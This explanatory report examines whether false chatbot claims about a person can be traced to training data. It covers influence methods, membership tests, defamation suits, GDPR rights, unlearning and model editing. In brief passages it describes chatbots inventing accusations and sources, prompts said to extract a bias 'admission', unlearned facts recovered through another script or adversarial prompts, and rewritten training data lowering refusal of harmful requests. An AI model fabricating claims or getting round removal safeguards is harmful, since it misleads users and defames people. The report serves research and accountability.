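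### Tracing through a substitute model

If the real model is secret, an outsider can calculate influence scores on a similar one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested this with TRAK. In their language test, the model to explain was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 pieces of Wikipedia text.

The researchers trained substitute models on the same data and used them to score every training example. To check the scores, they used versions of the original model trained on 50 random subsets of the data. For a given text, they calculated the correlation between the predicted ranking of these versions, based on the scores, and the actual ranking.

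| Model used to calculate the scores | Size compared with the original | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another GPT-2 of the same design | 100% | 0.169 |
| DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| A tiny GPT-2 variant | 3% | 0.104 |

The smaller DistilGPT2 did almost as well as a model of the original design, but even the best correlation is low.

In a similar test with image classifiers, design mattered more than size. A deeper version of the original reached 0.277, while a different design with about as many parameters reached 0.099. Training a substitute to imitate the original's outputs made little difference in any of the tests. An outsider who can question a chatbot therefore can't make up for not knowing its design by training a substitute on its answers.

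GPT-2 without fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text gave slightly better scores (0.182) than the fine-tuned version (0.161). So the scores may mostly reflect which texts resemble each other, rather than what a particular model learned from them.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the outsider has all the training data, which matters more for Voss. With a commercial chatbot, she would have to substitute the data as well, for example by using Olmo 3 and its public text. Searching that text with OLMoTrace or infini-gram could show that the blog post was available to at least one developer. She could also check Common Crawl's public index of web addresses to see whether and when its crawler saved the page. Many developers train on Common Crawl, but they filter it differently, so a particular company may have removed the page.

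### What companies must disclose

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the large public datasets they used, the names of their web crawlers and the period in which the crawlers ran. They also list the top 10% of the website domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

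Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, when the data was collected and whether it contains personal information.

Neither law requires a list of pages or of the people they mention, so Voss couldn't find her documents from these summaries. If the blog post is on a large blogging platform, the platform's domain may appear in the EU list, but that wouldn't show whether the company used the post. If the post is on the reader's own small site, the domain will probably be missing even if the company used it. The collection dates are more useful because they can rule out pages published after collection ended.

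### Was the blog post in the training data?

Someone outside the company can use a membership test to try to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular document. A model usually gives a document a higher probability after training on it, but some documents are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them.

The best recent evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token second stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using the original data order. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they randomly chose one to insert into the training data. The released model, which had seen none of these documents at this stage, served as a comparison.

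The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and appeared in its training at most once. The measure is AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training document higher than a random unseen one (0.5 for guessing).

| What the tester can compare the model with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 at best |
| The public checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 |
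| The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 |

Voss would be in the first row only if the company let her see the probability the model gives the blog post. Even with the ideal comparison in the last row, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of those in the training data. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised it to 31.4%, mostly because of short posts from a question-and-answer site.

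Suppose Voss thinks there is a 50% chance that the company trained on the blog post. At the 3.8% detection rate, a positive test would raise that chance to 79%, but a negative test, which is far more likely, would lower it only to 49%. If she instead tested 1,000 pages, two of which were in the training data, she should expect about ten false alarms and probably no correct detections.

Repetition makes detection much easier. For scientific papers, the share detected at the same 1% error rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. Each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Fifty near-identical copies of a report about Voss might therefore be detectable as a group, but a test on one copy couldn't show which of the fifty the company had used.

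It is also easier to detect training on a collection of documents than on a single one. With the ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, while the earlier public checkpoint required 87. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a better chance than a person with one blog post. The newspaper would still need similar articles that the model had never seen, and newer articles are a risky choice because they differ in topic and vocabulary. In tests by Shi and colleagues, poorly matched documents changed the AUC of one method by 0.42.

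With well-matched documents, the best of the 18 methods that Shi and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 0.68. That score depended heavily on maths exercises written for training sets. The methods that worked reasonably well averaged 0.86 on those exercises and 0.59 on everything else. Accuracy improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but hardly at all from there to 32 billion. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no method significantly better than chance at separating the two groups on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

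Even a reliable positive result would show only that the model had trained on the blog post, or perhaps on a close copy. It wouldn't show that the post made the model call Voss unreliable.

### Asking the model where it learned something

Asking the chatbot for its source is unreliable because an ordinary model has no record of its sources. If the question mentions the blog post, the answer may simply repeat that suggestion.

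Shi and colleagues included two methods that question the model. In one, the model is given the name of the dataset and the beginning of a passage, and has to continue it. In the other, it has to pick out the original passage from altered versions. Across four OLMo 2 models, both methods had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A much simpler calculation, which compares a text's probability with how much a file-compression program can shrink it, reached 0.68 on the same models. The parameters therefore held some evidence that neither questioning method detected.

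Neither method involves asking the model where it learned a claim. That question seems harder to answer because the model would have to name a document without seeing any candidates. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) reports that quiz-style questions improved on earlier methods by an average of 20.6% across six models and four datasets. Shi and colleagues didn't test this quiz on their matched documents. Even if it works on them, detecting that a text was in the training data doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

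### Answers that come with links

When a chatbot has searched the web, Voss can read the linked page to see whether it supports the claim, but would need an experiment to find out whether the model used it. Some systems write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, so a linked page can support a claim without being its source. Pang and colleagues similarly distinguish identifiers that developers attach to documents before the model answers from sources that someone infers later.

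The experiment is to turn search off, paste the page's text into the question and then change it. Someone would ask for a description of Voss many times without the page, with the page as published, and with the criticism deleted. These invented figures show how often the model might call her unreliable in each case:

| Text given to the model | If the claim comes from the page | If it comes from the parameters |
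|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 70% |
| The page as published | 80% | 75% |
| The page without the criticism | 6% | 72% |

A tester can learn even more by changing a detail in the blog post, which complains that Voss "gets the verdicts wrong". If the tester changes "verdicts" to "dates" and the model then writes that she gets dates wrong, the model is using the post. If the model still mentions verdicts, it probably learned the complaint in training.

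The results may also be mixed, because a model can combine a page with what it already learned. The test may not reproduce the original answer exactly, because the search software may have fetched other pages without linking to them, or the company may have changed the model since. It helps to save the full answer, its links and the date as soon as the claim appears.

### Models trained to name their sources

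A developer can train a model to label its answers with their source. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with tags for whole datasets. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, covering subjects such as medical advice and fictitious authors. The training data included each example both in its normal form and with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer puts the marker before a question, the model adds a tag to its answer.

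The tags were right about 96% of the time on new questions. But a separate 1-billion-parameter model, trained to sort text by dataset, was right about 98% of the time without using the main model's internals, because the five datasets differ so much in subject and style. Mo and colleagues counted a tag as correct if it named the dataset the question came from. They didn't remove datasets and retrain the model to see which ones had influenced the answer.

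In a harder test, each question needed facts from two sources. In over 99% of cases, both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts, though extra, wrong tags didn't lower this score. The models answered only 21% to 30% of these questions correctly, so a correct tag does not indicate a correct answer.

A dataset tag would be too broad for Voss because it might name a web crawl with billions of pages. Mo and colleagues also tried 199 separate tags for the fictitious authors, which is closer to a tag for each website, and the models still did better than methods that match text. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether tags would work for millions of overlapping sources, and that developers can't add them to a model they have already trained.

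Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues developed in 2024, is more precise because the model cites the identifier of a single document. To make the citations reliable, the researchers had to train on several versions of each document, which would take a lot of computation for billions of web pages. They also used documents with clearly stated facts, whereas rumours and judgements about a person are often scattered or implied.

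Both systems would have trouble with the false claim that Voss was convicted of fraud. No document supports the claim, but their training examples pair answers with a source, so the models learn to name one. A model might well cite one of Voss's own court reports. To avoid this, developers would also have to train the model on unsupported claims, with "no source" as the correct answer.

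## What would a trace prove in a complaint or lawsuit?

Suppose Mara Voss asks a lawyer about the chatbot's claim that she was convicted of fraud. The lawyer will want to know who first made the accusation, whether the company was at fault when its model repeated or invented it, and whether the company has to explain where the claim came from. A single trace is unlikely to answer all three questions. A list of influential documents may lead to an author, but it doesn't show what anyone at the company knew, and the company may owe her an explanation even if it was careful.

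### Falsity and fault

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to a third party, that it harmed them, and that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

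Two rules make actual malice hard to prove against a company, as Adams (2026) explains in the Delaware court ruling *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The evidence must be clear and convincing, whereas most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. It must also show the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the publication, not just that of the organisation.

Court records could show that the conviction claim is false. Calling Voss "an unreliable journalist" is harder to sue over, because US courts generally don't treat an opinion as defamatory unless it implies false facts. The blog post makes a factual claim, that she "gets the verdicts wrong", but the chatbot's sentence doesn't. A trace to the post would explain where the opinion came from, but wouldn't make it a factual claim.

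### What a source document would change

No document in the example says that Voss was convicted, so her only possible defendant is the company. If a blogger had falsely written that she was, she could sue the blogger over the post without showing that any chatbot had learned from it. But many US states allow only one to three years from first publication to sue, and a post in a model's training data may already be older than that.

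Influence would matter if Voss also wanted the blogger to pay for the harm the chatbot did. Under the usual US rule, whoever first published a statement is responsible for its repetition if that repetition was reasonably foreseeable. Voss would have to show that the chatbot was repeating this post, not a copy of it or a guess.

The company wouldn't escape liability just by pointing to the blogger, because someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first published it. The source could still affect whether the company was at fault. An editor who relied on a respected newspaper is easier to defend than one who relied on an anonymous comment, but it's unclear how this applies when no one at the company read the source.

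An exact match could also help the company claim protection under Section 230, a US statute that shields websites from most liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, discusses why the statute doesn't protect content that an AI system generates. But if a chatbot reproduced a blog post word for word, the company could at least argue that someone else provided the content. That argument would be weaker for a paraphrase, and the company couldn't make it for an accusation that no person had made.

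### An accusation with no possible source

Walters v. OpenAI was the first of these disputes to reach a judgment. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters was never a party to that lawsuit, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025).

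In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in Walters's defamation suit. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the court's reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer. Walters offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken, or that OpenAI had failed to take them. He didn't dispute the testimony of OpenAI's expert about the company's efforts to reduce errors, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

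A trace would hardly have helped, because the model's training data ended before the foundation filed its lawsuit, which was enough to show that the summary was invented. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would make things up. The court replied that that standard would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

A later plaintiff would need evidence of a more specific failure. For example, internal traces might show that a company knew its model tended to generate claims that court reporters had committed the crimes they covered, and ignored an affordable fix. Walters had no such evidence, and Goldman thinks his case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons.

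### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

Starbuck v. Google has progressed further. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued in October 2025 over 22 statements generated by Google's AI tools, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. He alleges that all are false, and Google doesn't contend that any are true.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. The ruling allows the case to proceed to discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, but it doesn't decide whether Google defamed anyone. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations and considers only whether the plaintiff could win. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, an early Google chatbot, but the 22 statements date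 from August to October 2025, long after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

Starbuck's case rests partly on the chatbot's output about itself. According to the complaint, it generated responses stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The user count would help show that other people had received the false statements about him, and the output about bias would help show actual malice.

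Google objects that Starbuck calls the chatbot unreliable but asks the court to believe its output, and argues that manipulative prompts produced the admission of bias. Adams declined to settle either point before discovery. She reasoned that the chatbot might possibly track its users and understand its own design, and that its output about both might be correct, though she called the theory of engineered bias "sensational".

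Google's first objection isn't decisive, since a witness can be wrong about one subject and right about another. A stronger objection is that a model's parameters don't contain a log of its conversations with other users or a record of its developers' motives. Even for finding out what a model was trained on, questioning it is a poor method. If the user count is real, Google's servers should hold the data behind it, and evidence of a plan to harm Starbuck would be in emails and training records. The chatbot's statements have helped the case reach the stage where Starbuck can request this material, but they are very weak evidence for either claim.

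Starbuck's letters to Google may be more important, though the judge hasn't seen them. Google's legal department received them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. If the letters described the same accusations, and the people responsible for the chatbot read them and did nothing, the letters would be evidence of what Google knew.

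Starbuck also alleges that the chatbot invented sources for its accusations. Adams notes that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of malice. Checking whether a cited article exists is an easy kind of trace, but those cases concern fabrication by people, and a model's false citation doesn't show what anyone at Google believed.

### Comparing the answer with the linked pages

The comparison with a source is simpler still in Keene v. Google, a federal case in Illinois about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows such lawsuits, describes his main allegation that an Overview in May 2025 falsely stated he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". According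 to the complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

Keene does have an old drug conviction. *Black Bird* tells how he befriended a suspected serial killer in prison to get information from him, so the software may have confused the two men.

In *Google* (2026), Google argued that ordinary users wouldn't take an Overview as fact because of its disclaimers, according to Mealey's. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and treated it as disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging further false statements as late as September 28. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported the filing the next day. As a limited public figure, Keene will have to prove actual malice, and he relies mainly on having told Google in May 2025 about the errors.

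A German court has already based a decision partly on such a comparison, in a case about companies. In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction after Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says the error came from a warning notice about a different company. Google invoked the legal protection that search engines have when they list other people's pages. According to a summary quoted by Techdirt, the court found that none of the linked sources contained the false connections and treated the Overview as Google's own content. ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, reports that Google had not corrected the errors even after a cease-and-desist letter.

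The court could reach that result without training data or influence scores, because the relevant pages were linked. If a linked page had made the same accusation, Google would have had a better argument that it was only passing on someone else's statement.

### The European right to a source

In Europe, Voss could file a complaint about the missing explanation itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company what personal data it processes about them. If the company didn't collect the data from them, Article 15(1)(g) entitles them to "any available information as to their source". They don't have to prove fault or harm first. Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't.

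A company can argue about what "available" means. If it has a searchable index of its training data, it could easily list the pages that name Voss. If it has no index, it may reply that the information isn't available and the law doesn't require it to build one. That reading would reward companies for keeping poor records, which is hard to reconcile with their duty under the same law to be able to demonstrate compliance. According to the GDPR's introductory text, a company that can't give the origin of data because it used various sources should provide general information. An answer such as "publicly accessible websites" might meet that standard without helping Voss.

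Influence scores are a harder case than a name search because a company would have to estimate them for each claim. It seems doubtful that they count as available information before anyone has calculated them. For the false conviction claim, an honest reply would be that the model generated it and that a search found no document that states it.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these duties in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block answers containing it only by also blocking other information about the person. The group also complained that OpenAI's reply to an access request didn't disclose what data the company held about the person or where the data came from.

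noyb filed the second complaint in Norway in March 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual. ChatGPT had falsely told Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons and was sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb searched newspaper archives for a similar case that might explain the story and found none.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the Norwegian complaint and had since added web search to the version of ChatGPT involved. noyb confirmed that the newer version no longer called Holmen a murderer, but argued that the false data might still be inside the model. Neither complaint seems to have produced a ruling by mid-2025.

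The lack of a source doesn't weaken Holmen's complaint, because the duty of accuracy doesn't depend on where an error came from. Disclaimers may also be a weaker defense than they were in Georgia. A task force of European data protection authorities wrote in 2024 that warning users about errors helps with transparency but doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

### Which answers need a source, and for whom?

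A company that wanted to explain its model's answers would still have to decide which ones to trace. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that no single rule can cover every use. For example, a newsworthy claim clearly needs a source, unlike "grass is green". They propose that the affected groups first agree on the use in question, then negotiate what attribution should achieve, and finally choose a method.

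The choice of method depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to check a claim needs text that resembles it. A payment scheme based on each document's contribution needs an estimate of influence. If writers only want acknowledgement, a public list of everything used in training may be enough, even for texts that had no measurable effect.

Wührl and colleagues' framework lists five stakeholder groups: creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and readers. It leaves out the person an answer describes, although they allow for further parties. Adding that person would change the negotiation. Creators in the framework usually want credit, but someone who wrote a false accusation may prefer not to be found. If AI companies paid for each use of a page, the blogger who complained about Voss could earn money whenever a chatbot repeated the complaint.

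Wührl and colleagues also suggest that when hundreds of documents match, rare content should be listed before common content. Among similar documents, the oldest should come first, since otherwise people could earn credit by copying. This would help Voss find where an accusation began, though not necessarily which document the model learned it from.

### How much could a ranked list prove?

Courts and regulators would need different evidence for different points, and a ranked list contributes to only some of them.

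| Point to prove | Best evidence | Use of a ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| A page makes the accusation | The page itself | Finds the page |
| No training document makes it | A search of all the data, with a known miss rate | Limited |
| The company trained on the page | The company's records | None, if the list comes from another developer's data |
| The page caused the model's claim | Retraining without the page and its copies | Suggests what to remove |
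| The company knew of the error | Letters, emails and test results | None, unless staff had seen it |

The method's error rate hardly matters for the point in the first row. Even a method that is usually wrong can find a page that plainly makes the accusation, and a judge can confirm that by reading the page.

Error rates matter much more when a search finds nothing. Suppose that, before the search, there is a 50% chance that some training document accuses Voss of fraud. In the largest published test, BM25 returned a supporting passage for 84.5% of facts and TrackStar for 51.5%. If each method were as likely to find an existing document about Voss, and someone read all the results, an empty list would lower the chance from 50% to 13% for BM25 and to 33% for TrackStar. Either result would make it more likely than not that no such document exists. But the test used well-documented facts, so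 the true chances that a document exists would probably be higher.

Causation is the hardest point to prove. An influence score isn't the probability that a page caused a claim, and no one has measured how often the highest-ranked page is the real cause in a commercial model. Before letting a jury hear expert evidence, US federal courts consider whether the expert's method has been tested and has a known error rate. A score from a substitute model would be weak on both criteria. An expert with access to the real model and its data could present a stronger case, but mostly by using the scores to choose documents for a retraining experiment.

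That experiment could be too expensive for the amount in dispute. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million, while Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and apparently $250 million in a later paragraph. A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain, but the company could reply that its own model behaves differently.

Repetition adds a legal difficulty because if either the blog post or its reworded copy would have been enough on its own to produce the model's claim that Voss is unreliable, each author can blame the other. Courts have long dealt with this problem, for example when two fires merge and either would have burned down the house. They often hold each party responsible if its contribution was substantial.

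### Blaming the wrong page

A mistaken trace can harm someone who had nothing to do with the accusation. In the Voss example, a company that automatically named BM25's top result as "the source" would blame Voss herself for the false conviction claim and her editor for the remark about her work.

Having a language model check the results would reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. When Chang and colleagues traced wrong answers, 7.1% of the retrieved passages counted as supporting those answers. In a hand-checked sample from their main test, 13% of the passages marked as supporting a fact didn't support it. If both rates held for a company that received 1,000 complaints and listed ten pages for each, it would mark about 710 pages as sources of false claims, and about 90 of those pages wouldn't support the claim.

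Those 90 authors might receive legal threats or lose advertisers. Naming a website as the source of a libel makes a factual claim that can damage a reputation, so the company could face a second defamation problem. It would be safer to report only what a page contains, and to have a person read it before anyone contacts the author.

Tracing could also help people suppress accurate criticism. Suppose a politician dislikes a chatbot's true statement about an old conviction. A list of influential documents would show the politician which news reports to attack first, and the politician could present the ranking as technical proof that those reports had distorted the model. A high influence score doesn't mean that a document is false or unfair. If companies granted removal requests based on these scores, they could remove the most informative reporting first.

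People may also try to manipulate the ranking, perhaps with a method already used in false copyright claims. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at the Lumen database of takedown notices, described more than 30,000 notices that followed a similar pattern, in which the senders made backdated copies of critical articles and then claimed that the originals infringed on them. A tracing rule that treats the oldest copy as the source would be open to the same trick unless someone checked the dates independently, for example in a web archive.

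### Tracing inside the company

Many of these problems are less serious when a developer uses tracing to investigate its own model. An engineer who follows a wrong lead loses some time, but no outsider gets the blame. The developer can also test a suspicion by changing the training data, which Voss can't do.

Even a fairly inaccurate method can be useful. If TrackStar found apparent sources at the rate Chang and colleagues reported for wrong answers, someone investigating 100 complaints would find one for about 28 of them by reading 1,000 passages. That would take about 33 hours at two minutes per passage. The investigator should still search for the person's name first.

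A developer can also compare complaints, which no single complainant can do. If several involve court reporters and the traces keep returning the reporters' own articles, the developer has good reason to suspect that its model confuses reporters with the defendants they write about. It can test this with invented reporters, without first proving which article caused which accusation.

Lawyers may advise against keeping such records because an internal report that links a model to a recurring false accusation could later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. But under US law, deliberately avoiding the truth can also be evidence of actual malice, so a company that had received a clear complaint would take a risk by refusing to investigate. In Europe, the duty to take every reasonable step against inaccurate data is another reason to investigate.

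## Does finding the documents make it possible to correct the model?

Suppose the company has found the blog post, the reworded copy and the media-bias essay. It wants its model to stop calling Mara Voss unreliable and to stop claiming that she was convicted of fraud, which is false and not stated in any document. Most of the possible remedies don't need a trace.

| Remedy | Does it need a trace? | Does it change the current model? |
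|---|---|---|
| Correcting or removing the web page | Yes, to a supporting document | No |
| Deleting documents and retraining | Yes, to influential documents | No, it produces a new model |
| Unlearning | No, examples of the claim are enough | Yes |
| Editing the stored fact | No | Yes |
| Training on corrective text | No | Yes |
| Blocking output about a name | No | No |

### Correcting the page

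Voss can ask the blogger to correct or delete the post. This takes little effort, and it helps quickly if the chatbot fetches the post while answering. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, and it may not affect later models either, because developers often train on old Common Crawl snapshots that contain the original page. The reworded copy also stays online, and the conviction claim has no page to correct.

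Europeans can also ask a search engine to stop listing a page in results for their name. Google receives such requests for about 47,000 web addresses a month, 84% of them from private individuals, according to Staufer. But the page stays online, so a crawler can still collect it.

### Deleting documents and retraining

The surest way to remove a document's influence is to train the model again without it. Few companies would spend $2.75 million, roughly the cost of training Olmo 3, on one complaint. But they could collect deletion requests and apply them all when they train their next model. Even if they had to pay for an extra training run, handling 1,000 complaints at once would bring the cost down to about $2,750 each.

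The harder problem is choosing what to delete. These invented results show how the probability of "is an unreliable journalist" might change:

| Documents deleted before retraining | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Denial | 31% |
| Blog post | 29% |
| Blog post and reworded copy | 10% |
| Media-bias essay | 5% |
| Blog post, reworded copy and essay | 1% |

Deleting the denial, which BM25 ranks first, makes the claim slightly more probable. Deleting the blog post barely helps while the copy remains. Deleting the essay works well, but it would also change what the model writes about other reporters at small newspapers, and the essay is a legitimate opinion piece that never mentions her.

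Even a complete list of supporting documents may not be enough to correct the model. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the evidence for certain facts and retrained their models, which still answered correctly on more than half of those facts. If Voss's 400 bylined reports together cause the conviction claim, the company would have to delete all of them, her life's work, from the training data.

Deletion can have lasting effects when a filter catches most of the data on a subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers on that subject. The models improved, but they still had noticeably less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. The equivalent for Voss would be to delete every page that names her, whether or not it criticises her.

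### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested what developers can usefully do with the examples that an influence method picks (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, September 2026). They fine-tuned four models, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 example conversations, then measured how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer.

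The researchers used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples that seemed to most encourage declining and the 1,600 that seemed to most discourage it. In separate training runs, they deleted one of these groups, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and rewrote its answers. They did the same with random examples. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order, so a different shuffle can't explain the results.

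Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was no more reliable than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the selected answers worked much better. The table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced those answers with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer".

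| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Along with the improvement, the model's refusals became less accurate. When the original OLMo2-7B declined a question, the question was unanswerable 77% of the time. After the discouraging examples were rewritten, that fell to 68%.

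Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with refusals of harmful requests. OLMo2-7B originally scored 0.841 on the safety test HarmBench. Deleting the training examples that most increased refusal lowered the score only to 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it slightly more. Rewriting the first group so that the assistant agreed to help lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631.

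It's surprising that deletion did so badly, because influence scores are meant to predict the effect of changing an example's weight. The model may have learned the same habit from thousands of other examples. In the DATE-LM test, the model learned each false answer from roughly 60 altered examples, and removing ten well-chosen ones was very effective. Deletion may therefore work best when the evidence is concentrated in a few documents.

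The study covers only fine-tuning, and it tests the model's habits rather than facts about people. Rewriting is also harder to apply to web pages. A developer can replace the answer in an example conversation, but changing the blogger's complaint to praise would mean training the model on a fake review.

The results are more relevant to the conviction claim. The researchers chose examples using questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises. "When was Mara Voss convicted?" would belong to the second group. Better training on such questions could help many people at once, without a separate trace for each person. But even the best models in the table still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

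### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. A simple method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise this quantity:

loss on text to keep − loss on text to forget

Training makes the unwanted text less probable, while the other term in the loss preserves the rest of what the model has learned. This needs much less computation than retraining. Engineers can write the unwanted text themselves, as questions about Voss followed by the false answer, so they don't need to find a source document. But the loss on that text can grow without limit, and if they train for too long, the model may start to produce nonsense.

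Researchers usually test unlearning on invented authors, because they can train one model with the facts and another without them. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, did this with 174 combinations of language and script. They trained models on facts in one language, unlearned the facts in that language, and then asked about them in others. They measured what was left with this formula, where p is the probability of the correct answer:

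access left = (p after unlearning − p if never trained) / (p before unlearning − p if never trained)

The share removed is 1 minus this number. The table compares gradient difference with two other methods, SimNPO and RMU. SimNPO reduces the answer's probability less strongly as the answer becomes unlikely, and RMU disrupts the model's internal state when it processes the text to be forgotten.

| Method | Removed in the original language | Average removed in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
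|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

A figure above 100% means that the answer became less probable than in a model that had never seen the fact.

A model can still produce an unlearned fact when the question is written in a different script. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned an author's genre using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for questions in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked in the normal Hindi script. Wording matters too. After unlearning, an English request beginning "Tell me the full name" gave the right answer a probability of 0.827, compared with 0.621 for a version beginning "What is the full name".

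Unlearning in every language would close more of these gaps, but in the same study it also did more damage to facts that the model was supposed to keep. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports a similar conflict with gradient difference. All the questions behind these figures were in English:

| Language used for unlearning | Probability of facts to forget | Probability of facts about other authors |
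|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Hindi | 0.78 | 0.94 |

A model never trained on the facts to be forgotten gave them a probability of 0.09. By Skow and colleagues' formula, unlearning in Hindi therefore left 78% of the access to those facts in English. Unlearning in English removed all of it but did the most harm to the model's knowledge of other authors.

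A rumour that appears in many wordings isn't necessarily harder to unlearn. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), facts learned from several paraphrases were at least as easy to unlearn as facts learned from one wording in 44 of 48 comparisons. But unlearning had little effect in some tests where the facts were part of longer passages with other information, as they are on most web pages.

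Staufer, reviewing earlier research, warns that people can often recover removed information with adversarial prompts or a little extra training. The company could also bring back the claim about Voss by accident when it next updates its model with further training.

### Editing the stored fact

Model editing tries to change one fact by changing a small part of the model. Researchers first look for the layers that help the model recall the fact. They can then treat one layer as a lookup table, in which a grid of numbers, W, turns the internal pattern for a name, k, into an output, Wk. To get a different output, v, the simplest change is:

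new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

kᵀ is k written as a row, so the added term is a grid of the same size as W. Multiplying the new grid by k gives exactly v. For someone else's pattern, m, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (k · m)/(k · k). If m has the same magnitude as k and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, the output for that person shifts by 60% of the correction meant for Voss. The property dealer with the same surname might have such a pattern, and the model might then generate a denial of his real conviction. Practical methods adjust the formula to reduce this effect on other people.

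An edit takes little compute once researchers have chosen a layer, but it may not change the model's claim for every way of referring to a person. For example, an edit made using the name "Mara Voss" may not carry over to "the court reporter who covered the accountant's trial", because the two phrases produce different patterns in the model. In a 2025 study of false claims, Slocum and colleagues found that editing did not implant knowledge deeply. They tested general claims, though, and there is little good evidence about little-known people. It's also unclear what an editor should change to remove a claim like "is an unreliable journalist", which may depend on many associations.

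### Training on corrective text

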